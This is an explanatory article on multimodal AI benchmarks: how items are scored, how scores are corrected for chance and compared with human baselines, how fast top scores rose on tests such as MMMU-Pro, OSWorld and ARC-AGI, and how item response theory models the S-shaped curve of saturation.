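# Benchmark saturation in multimodal AI evaluation: how top scores rise and when a test stops telling leading models apart

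## What does a score on a multimodal benchmark mean?

A multimodal AI model is a program that accepts several kinds of input, such as text together with photographs, charts, scanned pages or video, and produces an answer, usually in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A user can show such a model an X-ray and ask which organ looks abnormal, and the model replies with some reasoning and a conclusion. Some models can also operate a computer by looking at a screenshot of the desktop and replying with a mouse click or a line of typing.

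Researchers compare these models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Its top score is the highest score any model has reached on it by a given date. On several multimodal benchmarks, the top score has risen within a few years from not much better than guessing to close to the maximum. How much that rise means depends on how answers are scored and what the resulting percentage is compared with.

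### One item, from image to mark

The most familiar test of this kind is *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), a set of 11,550 college-level questions with figures from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. A year later, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made a harder version, *MMMU-Pro*, by removing many questions that models could answer without the picture and raising the usual number of answer options from four to ten.

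One MMMU-Pro item shows three photographs and asks which of them is a "panning blur", an effect made by swinging the camera along with a moving subject so that the subject stays fairly sharp and the background blurs. The seven options are each photo alone, two of the possible pairs, all three, and none. The answer key, which the model never sees, lists G, "Photo 3".

The tester sends the model the image, the question, the options, and an instruction to think step by step and end with a line containing the word "Answer" and one letter. GPT-4o replied that the subject of the first photo seemed frozen with no blur behind it, that the blur in the second did not fit a panning shot, and that the third showed a moving car against a blurred background, and it answered G. A program finds the letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. Here the letters matched, so the item counted as correct.

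Only the letter counts toward the score on a multiple-choice item, so a model can get credit even when its reasoning is nonsense. In *MathVista*, Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had people check 250 replies from Google's Bard chatbot to visual mathematics questions. The answer was right but the explanation was entirely wrong in 8.1% of the replies and partly wrong in another 6.8%.

Finding the answer in a model's reply can be difficult because models write long replies in many styles. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues wrote text-matching rules that look for numbers and concluding phrases. If the rules find no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, the program picks an option at random, so a model that never answers still scores about the same as one that guesses. Lu and colleagues instead used another language model, GPT-4, which extracted the answer correctly in more than 99.5% of cases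 in a trial on 200 examples.

The score itself is normally accuracy:

accuracy = number of items answered correctly / number of items

Every item counts equally toward the score, so subjects with more items affect it more. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with vision, scored 41.7% on MMMU's 2,784 test items in technology and engineering and 76.3% on its 947 items in the humanities and social sciences. Its overall accuracy was 55.7%, but it would have been 59.9% if the six disciplines had counted equally.

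### Kinds of multimodal benchmark

MMMU tests knowledge and reasoning as much as sight. Other benchmarks concentrate on a particular kind of visual material.

CharXiv (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models read charts, using 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Each chart comes with four descriptive questions (about the title, the axis labels, the number of ticks and so on) and one reasoning question, which requires comparing or estimating values. Models answer in a few words of their own. Because people type Greek letters and formulas in many ways, the benchmark uses GPT-4o to judge whether an answer agrees with the key.

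*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) contains 50,000 questions about 12,767 images of document pages. The pages come from an archive of industry documents, some typewritten and some handwritten, and the questions are about things people would look up, such as the ZIP code on a letter. Under plain accuracy, one misread character makes an answer wrong, so the main metric gives partial credit based on how many characters differ between the answer and the key.

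MathVista is a visual mathematics benchmark of 6,141 items, most of them gathered from 28 earlier datasets. The items cover geometry diagrams, function plots, tables and puzzle figures. About 55% are multiple choice, and the rest require a number or a list as the answer.

For *Video-MME*, Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024) collected video clips and wrote questions about them by hand. The benchmark has 900 videos, from 11 seconds to an hour long, and 2,700 question-answer pairs, according to *OmniVideo-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to reason over sound and video. Fu and colleagues found that every model scored lower as the videos got longer, and that adding subtitles and audio raised scores considerably. A score on a video benchmark can therefore depend partly on text and sound.

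In computer-use benchmarks, by contrast, each item is a task to carry out. *OSWorld* (2024) presents 369 tasks in a working computer system, using software such as office programs, a web browser and an image editor. In the setting *Agent S* (2024) describes, the model receives screenshots and a text listing of the elements on the screen, and it controls the mouse and keyboard. *AgentStore* (2024) explains that each task pairs an instruction in ordinary language with a hand-written scoring script. The script checks the result on the machine, so there is no answer letter to extract.

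The last group is visual puzzles. The best known is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. In its original form, each item shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule has changed them. The model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI is a multimodal test only if the tester shows the model the grids as images. Many testers give them as text instead, with a digit for each colour, so a model can do well without processing any images.

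### Chance, people and the ceiling

A percentage score needs reference points, the lowest of which is the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. Chance is 25% on questions with four options and 10% on questions with ten, but the chance level of a real benchmark rarely matches these figures exactly. Random choice gets 22.1% on MMMU's validation set (the 900 items that developers may use for tuning), because some questions are open and the number of options varies. It gets 12.8% on the ten-option form of MMMU-Pro, because some items have fewer than ten options. When models must write their own answers, the chance level is close to zero.

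A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on the same items. For MMMU, 90 college seniors, three per subject, each answered 30 questions in their own field. They could consult textbooks but not search the internet. MathVista's baseline comes from crowd workers with at least a high school diploma, who had 20 minutes for five questions. A model that scores 70% on both therefore beats the people on MathVista and trails even the weakest students on MMMU, so the comparison depends as much on who was tested as on the model. Nobody took MMMU-Pro to set its baseline. Yue and colleagues estimated the human scores from the students' earlier answers to the MMMU questions that the two benchmarks share.

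| Benchmark | Form of the answers | Score from guessing | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (validation set) | mostly multiple choice, usually four options | 22.1% | 76.2% to 88.6%, college seniors |
| MMMU-Pro | multiple choice, usually ten options | 12.8% | 73.0% to 85.4%, estimated |
| MathVista | 55% multiple choice | 17.9% | 60.3%, crowd workers |
| DocVQA | text copied from the page | 0% | 94.4% |
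| CharXiv, reasoning questions | a few words or a number | 10.8%, GPT-4o guessing without the chart | 80.5%, in-house participants |

The CharXiv score for guessing is a text-only score, meaning the score a model gets without the image. It is not quite a chance level, because GPT-4o could still read the question and use common sense.

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get. It falls below 100% when the answer key contains mistakes or a question has more than one defensible answer, because a model can then be marked wrong for a correct answer. Annotators who examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU attributed 2% to faulty annotation and 1% to faulty answer extraction. Such faults account for a much larger share of errors when a model makes few mistakes of its own.

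### Why 60% on one test is not 60% on another

Suppose a model answers 108 of 180 items correctly (60%) on each of two benchmarks, one with four options per item and the other with ten. Suppose also that it either knows an answer or guesses blindly.

On the four-option test, a model that knows 84 of the 180 answers and guesses the other 96 gets a quarter of its guesses right, which adds 24 for a total of 108. On the ten-option test, a model has to know 100 answers to reach the same total, because only a tenth of its 80 guesses are right, which adds 8. A score of 60% therefore corresponds to knowing 47% of the answers on the four-option test and 56% on the ten-option test.

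The general rule follows from the same reasoning. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with chance level *c*, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*. Solving for *k* gives

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for chance, a score of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47 on the four-option test and (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.56 on the ten-option test. A model at chance level gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1, whatever the number of options.

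MMMU-Pro provides real data for checking the correction for guessing, because Yue and colleagues ran the same models on the same questions with few options and with many. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.7% to 54.0% with more options. If blind guessing explained the whole drop, the two corrected scores would be equal. The corrected scores, based on measured chance levels of 24.9% and 12.8%, are 53% and 47%. The correction removes a little under half of the gap, so something else must explain the rest.

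The most likely cause is the assumption that models guess blindly. A model that can rule out two of four options has an even chance on the remaining two, and extra options give it more ways to go wrong. One MMMU-Pro item asks for the minimum diameter of a copper bar and originally offered three values. GPT-4o's working was wrong, but it still picked the right value. With nine options, it computed a diameter of 55.68 mm, chose the nearest value and was marked wrong. The corrected score is best read as a rough allowance for luck, not as a measure of what a model knows.

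Correcting for guessing also doesn't help separate two models on a single test. It leaves their order unchanged, and while it widens the gap between their scores (by a third with four answer options), it increases the random error in those scores by the same proportion.

### Who reports the scores

Most published scores come from the companies that make the models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted 190 different benchmarks across 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. A developer can therefore choose from many benchmarks when deciding which results to show, and it usually runs the tests itself.

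Benchmark authors publish scores too, often on a public leaderboard, but these tables mix their own measurements with scores reported by others. In the main results for MMMU, Yue and colleagues tested GPT-4V themselves, while the models' makers supplied the scores for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which are marked with an asterisk. The answers to the larger test sets of MathVista and CharXiv are private so that they don't leak into training data.

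Independent testers run many models under one procedure. On Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) leaderboard, every model gets the same prompt and one attempt at each of about 1,700 questions. This makes the entries comparable with one another, but not with scores published elsewhere. Vals AI uses the four-option form, whereas the official MMMU-Pro score averages the ten-option form with one in which the question itself appears inside a screenshot or photo. In the benchmark authors' own runs, GPT-4o scored 64.7% on the four-option form, but its official score was about 52%. A uniform procedure can still produce faulty scores. The lowest entry on the leaderboard, Qwen 3.5 Plus, has 22.77%, which is below chance, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash has 81.91%. A fault in the run or in the extraction of answers seems more likely than an inability to process images.

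On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score on that leaderboard, 90.64%, and Claude Opus 5 was second with 89.88%. The gap is about 13 questions out of 1,700, and it is smaller than the standard deviation of the scores, which Vals AI puts at roughly one percentage point. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that the leading models score near the ceiling and the benchmark can no longer reliably tell them apart.

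## How fast have top scores risen on multimodal benchmarks?

Top scores on image benchmarks were rising steeply before chatbots. The yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, asked programs to sort photos into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among a program's five guesses. In 2012 a neural network later known as AlexNet got 84.7% right, about eleven points ahead of the runner-up. By 2015 the winner got 96.4%, more than the 94.9% scored by a researcher who had practised on the categories. VQA, short for visual question answering, asks short questions about everyday photos. The best score on its second version rose from about 69% in 2017 to 84% in 2022, passing the human baseline of 81%. On average, the top score rose about four points a year on ImageNet and three on VQA over these periods.

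The benchmarks of the chatbot era have moved several times faster, at least in their early years.

### Two years of MMMU-Pro

Scores from different testers don't join up into one history, so it helps to follow a single tester. These are some milestones from the four-option leaderboard of Vals AI, with the month in which each model version came out:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 64.0% |
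| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 68.8% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 81.3% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 88.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 89.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 90.6% |

OpenAI's o3 never held the record in this series, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out three weeks earlier and scored almost a point higher. Newer versions don't always do better. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 62.2%, nearly two points below the August version.

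The top score rose by 17.3 points between August 2024 and March 2025, or about 27 points a year. The rate then fell to about 9 points a year until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and to about 4 points a year between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1.

The slowdown looks milder if one counts wrong answers. The leading model missed 36% of the questions in August 2024, 19% in March 2025, 12.5% in November 2025 and 9.4% in September 2026. Errors fell by about half, then by a third, then by a quarter, over stretches of eight to ten months. A model that misses 12.5% of the questions can gain at most 12.5 points, so it can't match the first gain of 17 points.

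Other models followed the leaders closely. When o1 set its record, it cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). GPT-5 Mini, which OpenAI released eight months later, scored 1.5 points higher and cost $0.25 and $2. By September 2026, 45 of the 93 entries on the leaderboard had scored 80% or higher, a level that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of them to reach.

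The series stops there, but Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, lists later models on its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon lead with 89% each, and Gemini 4 Argon has 88%. The two testers' figures aren't interchangeable, but none of these newer models has passed 90%.

### How much did reasoning add?

The largest step in the series is the 8.6-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, OpenAI's first line of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That approach may not account for the whole rise, because o1 also differed from its predecessors in other ways.

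A cleaner comparison comes from models whose extra thinking a tester can switch on or off. Vals AI ran nine of them both ways:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 63.4% | 72.8% | 9.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 63.7% | 72.7% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 68.0% | 71.9% | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.7% | 77.5% | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.5% | 75.1% | 3.6 |
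| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (September 2025) | 72.5% | 75.4% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4% | 74.9% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.1% | 83.0% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 79.5% | 80.8% | 1.3 |

Turning thinking on raised the score every time, by a median of 3.6 points. Outside the two Grok models, the gain was always under 4 points. But Claude Opus 4.5 used about three times as many tokens per question with thinking on.

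These gains probably understate what reasoning contributes. Vals AI prompts every model to think step by step, so a model with thinking turned off still writes out some reasoning before it picks a letter. The gains therefore measure what long, trained reasoning adds to short, prompted reasoning.

Much of the rise came from better answers without thinking, as the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash show. With thinking off, the September version scored 11.5 points higher than the April one, about three times the gain from turning thinking on in the April version. Something in the five months of further training produced this improvement. Reasoning may account for some of it, if a model trained to write long solutions also learns to give better short ones, but the scores can't be used to tell.

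Extra thinking raises scores more when the task is to discover an unstated rule, as in ARC-AGI-2 (2025), a harder version of ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that GPT-5.2 scores 43.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high reasoning effort, 52.9% at the setting above it, and 72.9% inside a system that has the model refine its answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less from effort, scoring 64.6% on the low setting and 69.2% on high, with no further gain at the maximum.

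### Computer use

Scores on OSWorld rose faster while gains on MMMU-Pro slowed. When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its tasks. In July 2025 the maintainers rebuilt it as OSWorld-Verified and fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page of benchmark results on gentic.news. Any comparison across the rebuild, including the often-quoted rise from 12% to 66.3%, is therefore between slightly different tests.

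Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, dates each run since then. It separates models that work the screen on their own from agent frameworks, in which additional software plans the work, calls the model repeatedly and often lets it write code. Among models working alone, the record went like this:

- July 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9%
- October 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9%
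- January 2026: Kimi K2.5, 63.3%
- March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1%
- April 2026: Holo3, a specialised model from H Company, 80.4%
- August 2026: Claude Fable 5, 86.0%

That is a gain of 42 points in a year, against roughly 25 a year between the launch and July 2025.

People completed 72.4% of the tasks. When models passed that score depends on whether one counts agent frameworks and multiple attempts. An agent framework called Agent S3 reached 72.6% in December 2025, but it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. A framework with a single attempt per task scored 74.5% in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell 0.3 points short of the human score in March, and on 20 April both Kimi K2.6 (73.1%) and Holo3 passed it without a framework. The human score comes from the tasks before they were repaired, so differences of a point or two mean little.

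Frameworks raised scores a great deal in 2025. OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks alone and 56.0% inside a framework called Agent S2.5, in runs three days apart. The advantage had shrunk by the summer of 2026, when the best framework scored 90.2%, about four points more than Claude Fable 5 alone.

Higher step limits also account for some of the rise in scores between 2024 and 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

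OSWorld's developers have already produced a successor, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 much longer tasks. It awards partial credit for checkpoints and also counts the tasks in which a model met every checkpoint. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial-credit scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, both with 150 steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model, reports 77.9% in partial credit with 500 steps and 41.7% of tasks completed in full. The two sets of scores don't give a usable rate of progress, because the step limits differ and, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard *OSWorld 2*, Anthropic's run also used modified tasks and grading.

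### Puzzles

Some of the steepest rises were on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. Nine months later, Stanford HAI listed Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer, at 84.6%. OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra on the model's launch page in September 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

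Small teams' scores rose nearly as much. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest whose winning programs are open source and can run offline, without calling a large company's model. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small, unfamiliar two-dimensional games. A model gets no instructions and has to find out how each game works and how to win. Its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with a panel of people (Januschewsky, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

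A model took less than eight months to score almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though not under the standard conditions. OpenAI's table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5, from July, at 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and stores its notes. The run cost $26,000. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the difference to the software.

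In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also scored higher on an adapted setup (100%) than on the standard one (70.3%). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). On the standard setup alone, the top score rose by almost 80 points in eight months.

### Exams, charts and clocks

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, some with images, meant to be hard even for specialists and hard to answer with a quick internet search. Scores usually cover the whole exam, so they depend on a great deal of specialised knowledge as well as the ability to understand images. Stanford HAI found that the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% within a year. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with web search and code, according to Anthropic.

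Scores on MathVista and CharXiv also rose quickly. GPT-4V scored 49.9% on MathVista in October 2023, and o3 scored 86.8% in April 2025. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, GPT-4o scored 47.1% in June 2024, and GPT-5 scored 81.1% in August 2025, just above the human baseline of 80.5%.

Rarer kinds of charts remain difficult. Chartography, a 2026 benchmark from Surge AI, has 100 tasks on specialised types such as wind roses, Bode plots and candlestick charts, and it accepts any reading within a range that experts set for each chart. In Anthropic's tests without tools, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.6% and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.6%. When the models could crop the image and run code, they scored 83.0% and 86.2%, which narrowed the gap from 13 points to about 3.

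Reading an analogue clock is harder for models than most of the exam questions they now answer correctly. ClockBench (2025) contains 180 clock designs and 720 questions, and people answer about 90% correctly. Stanford HAI listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9% and GPT-5.4, the leader in March 2026, at 50.6%. Models' wrong answers were typically off by one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

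Progress on video is the hardest to follow, because the public leaderboards leave out many of the leading models and so can look stagnant. Video-MMMU asks questions about educational videos and has a human baseline of 74.4%. According to Stanford HAI, no model had reached that by the end of 2025, and the best, a small model called Keye-VL-1.5-8B, had 66%. But the strongest commercial model on that leaderboard was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Google reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model in November 2025.

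### When did models overtake people?

To put different tests on one chart, Stanford HAI divides each year's best score by the human baseline, so 105% means the model scored 5% higher than people did. By this measure, models have passed people on ImageNet and matched or nearly matched them on MMMU. On OSWorld they were still behind, at 66.3% against 72.4%, or 92% of the baseline. The dated runs above show that some frameworks had already passed that level when the report came out, and that models working alone did so soon after.

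Stanford HAI's MMMU comparison uses scores from two different tests. It puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.2%, 0.4 points below the best group of human experts at 88.6%. The 88.2% is Vals AI's result on MMMU-Pro, while the 88.6% comes from students who took the original MMMU. Vals AI makes the same comparison when it concludes that leading models have slightly surpassed the best human experts.

Yue and colleagues estimated that the best human group would score 85.4% on MMMU-Pro itself. Against that score, Gemini 3.1 Pro is at 103% of the human level rather than just under 100%, and Gemini 3 Pro had already passed it in November 2025. Against the weakest group, estimated at 73.0%, the first model to pass was o1 in December 2024. The date on which models "reached human level" on this benchmark can therefore shift by about a year and a half, depending on which people and which version of the test are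 used.

### The fastest and slowest climbs

The later high score in the table is not always the current record. For OSWorld, it comes from a model working without a framework, and for Humanity's Last Exam, from a model without tools. In the guessing column, CharXiv's figure is GPT-4o's score when it answered without seeing the chart.

| Benchmark and launch | Guessing | Score at launch | Human baseline | Baseline passed | Later high score | Reported by |
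|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, November 2023 | 22.1% | 55.7%, GPT-4V | 76.2% to 88.6% | lower end in September 2024, by o1 | 84.2%, GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI |
| MMMU-Pro with four options, September 2024 | 24.9% | 64.0%, GPT-4o | 73.0% to 85.4%, estimated | upper end in November 2025 | 90.6%, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Vals AI |
| MathVista, October 2023 | 17.9% | 49.9%, GPT-4V | 60.3% | 2024 | 86.8%, o3, April 2025 | OpenAI |
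| CharXiv reasoning, June 2024 | 10.8% | 47.1%, GPT-4o | 80.5% | August 2025 | 81.1%, GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI |
| OSWorld, April 2024 | about 0% | about 12% | 72.4% | April 2026, without a framework | 86.0%, Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | Yutori |
| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | a few percent | under 10% | none | | 60.9%, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | about 0% | 3%, o3 | 100%, panel | no | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | ARC Prize |
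| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness, March 2026 | about 0% | under 1% | 100%, panel | no | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| ClockBench, September 2025 | about 0% | 18.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 90% | no | 50.6%, GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Stanford HAI |

The top score on ARC-AGI-3 has risen by far the fastest in points per year, gaining almost 80 points in eight months. ARC-AGI-2 and ClockBench come next at around 60 points a year, though the ClockBench rate is based on only six months. OSWorld, Humanity's Last Exam and CharXiv have each risen around 30 points a year, and the two MMMU tests have risen slowest, at 13 to 16.

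Much of that order comes from where each benchmark started. GPT-4o already scored 64% on the four-option MMMU-Pro, which left 36 points to gain, while OSWorld had 88 left. A fairer comparison is the share of the remaining distance that models have covered. That share is 74% in 25 months on MMMU-Pro, 84% in 28 months on OSWorld, 74% in 18 months on MathVista, and 64% in 14 months on CharXiv. By this measure, progress has been slowest on Humanity's Last Exam, at a little over half in 20 months, while models covered 39% on ClockBench in about six months. ARC-AGI-2 still stands out, at 96% in a year and a half.

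Several jumps in top scores coincided with advances in the models or how they were used. The top MMMU-Pro score made its largest jump at the end of 2024, when reasoning models arrived with o1. ARC-AGI-2 scores rose when developers let models reason for much longer and refine their answers. OSWorld scores began to rise steeply in the second half of 2025, with agent frameworks and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 19 points more than Claude Sonnet 4 had a few months earlier. The timing suggests that these advances may have raised the scores, but developers usually change the training data, model size and training method all at once, and publish little about any of them. Only comparisons of the same model with and without thinking, tools or a framework isolate one cause at a time.

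Some of the rows end in 2025 because developers now report scores on other tests. The multimodal part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers Chartography, OSWorld 2.0, BenchCAD and GDP.pdf. In BenchCAD, models write code that rebuilds an industrial part from pictures of it, and GDP.pdf tests them on long professional documents. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra include OSWorld 2.0 and BenchCAD. Neither company gives a score for MMMU, MathVista or CharXiv.

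## Why do scores follow an S-shaped curve, and can the rise be forecast?

A benchmark score is limited by the chance level at the bottom and a ceiling at the top. When nearly every question is too hard for a model, a small improvement in the model adds few points. The same improvement adds many points when a large share of the questions is just within reach, and few again when only a handful remain unsolved. The score therefore follows a stretched S over time. Gains on MMMU-Pro could shrink while gains on OSWorld grew, even if the models were improving at the same pace on both.

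### From ability to score

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analysing exams, gives this curve a formula. For a single item, the probability *p* that a model answers correctly is

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, both measured on the same scale, as chess players and chess puzzles can be. The chance level is *c* and the ceiling is *d*. The slope *a* sets how sharply the probability changes with the gap between ability and difficulty, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

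The probability depends on ability and difficulty only through the gap between them. When the two are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is midway between chance and the ceiling. When ability is far below difficulty, the exponential becomes very large, the fraction shrinks towards zero, and the probability approaches chance. When ability is far above difficulty, the exponential approaches zero and the probability approaches the ceiling.

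In this example, a benchmark has ten-option questions that are all equally hard, with c = 0.1, d = 1, a = 1 and b = 0, and the best model's ability grows by one unit a year, from −3 to 3. At the start, exp(3) is 20.1, so the score is 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + 20.1) = 0.143. The last column of the table shows a second benchmark, whose questions are split equally among difficulties of −3, 0 and 3.

| Year | Ability | Score, one difficulty | Wrong answers, one difficulty | Score, three difficulties |
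|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 14% | 86% | 26% |
| 1 | −2 | 21% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | −1 | 34% | 66% | 45% |
| 3 | 0 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 4 | 1 | 76% | 24% | 65% |
| 5 | 2 | 89% | 11% | 74% |
| 6 | 3 | 96% | 4% | 84% |

Ability rises by the same amount every year, but the score on the first benchmark gains about 6 points in the first year, 21 in each of the two middle years and 6 in the last. Progress would therefore seem to be speeding up to someone who saw only the first half of the curve, and slowing down to someone who saw only the second.

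On the second benchmark, the score rises by 9 or 10 points every year. Its three groups of items follow separate S-curves that rise one after another, so their average is nearly straight. A wide mix of difficulties makes a benchmark last longer, but it also shrinks the score gap between two models of similar ability. Models one unit of ability apart differ by at most 10 points on the second benchmark and by up to 21 on the first.

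### Better scales near the top

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress near the maximum score. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's wrong answers, while going from 80% to 90% removes half of them. In the table's error column, wrong answers fall from 24% to 11% to 4% over the last two years, more than halving each time, although the score gains fewer points than before.

Error rates mislead at the other end. They fall only from 86% to 79% in the first year, when ability grew just as much. A rearrangement of the formula works at both ends:

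ln((p − c) / (d − p)) = a(θ − b)

The left side is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the score's distance above chance divided by its distance below the ceiling. The right side is a straight line in ability, so steady growth in ability raises the left side steadily. When chance is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, the left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and 90% means 9 to 1, a 2.25-fold increase. The same increase in odds takes a score from 10% to 20%, or from 50% to about 69%.

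This scale can show how much of the slowdown on MMMU-Pro comes from the shape of the curve. With a chance level of 24.9% and a ceiling of 100%, the rates of 27, 9 and 4 points a year on Vals AI's leaderboard become about 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 a year on the left side of the formula. The curve's shape therefore explains part of the slowdown, but the rate still falls fourfold. But if faulty answer keys held the ceiling at 92%, the three rates would be 2.1, 1.5 and 1.6, and most of the slowdown would disappear. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether progress slowed or the ceiling is low.

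### Stitching benchmarks onto one scale

Researchers have to infer ability from scores, and one benchmark gives useful information only in the middle of its curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks to cover a wider range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which applies the curve to a model's overall score on each benchmark rather than to single items, with chance fixed at 0 and the ceiling at 100%. It gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope.

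The index links two benchmarks through models that took both. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems. In the data Epoch AI publishes for these tests, the two models have no benchmark in common, but five other models took both tests. Those five scored 82% to 92% on the school problems and 1% to 7% on the competition problems, which indicates how much harder the competition problems are. The index can then put Llama 2 7B at 98 and GPT-5 at 150.

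The five linking models are on the flat parts of both curves, where large differences in ability barely change the score, so on their own they would connect the two curves only weakly. Other benchmarks help to connect them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs, and left out models with three or fewer scores. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the observed scores.

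The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the zero and the slope with WinoGrande, an older language test. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year from 2023 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150.

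Ho and colleagues tested whether such a trend can predict later progress by extending a straight line from the data available in September 2024. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new record after that cutoff was a reasoning model, which a trend fitted to earlier models couldn't account for. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimated rate to 0.42 units a year and made the underestimate larger.

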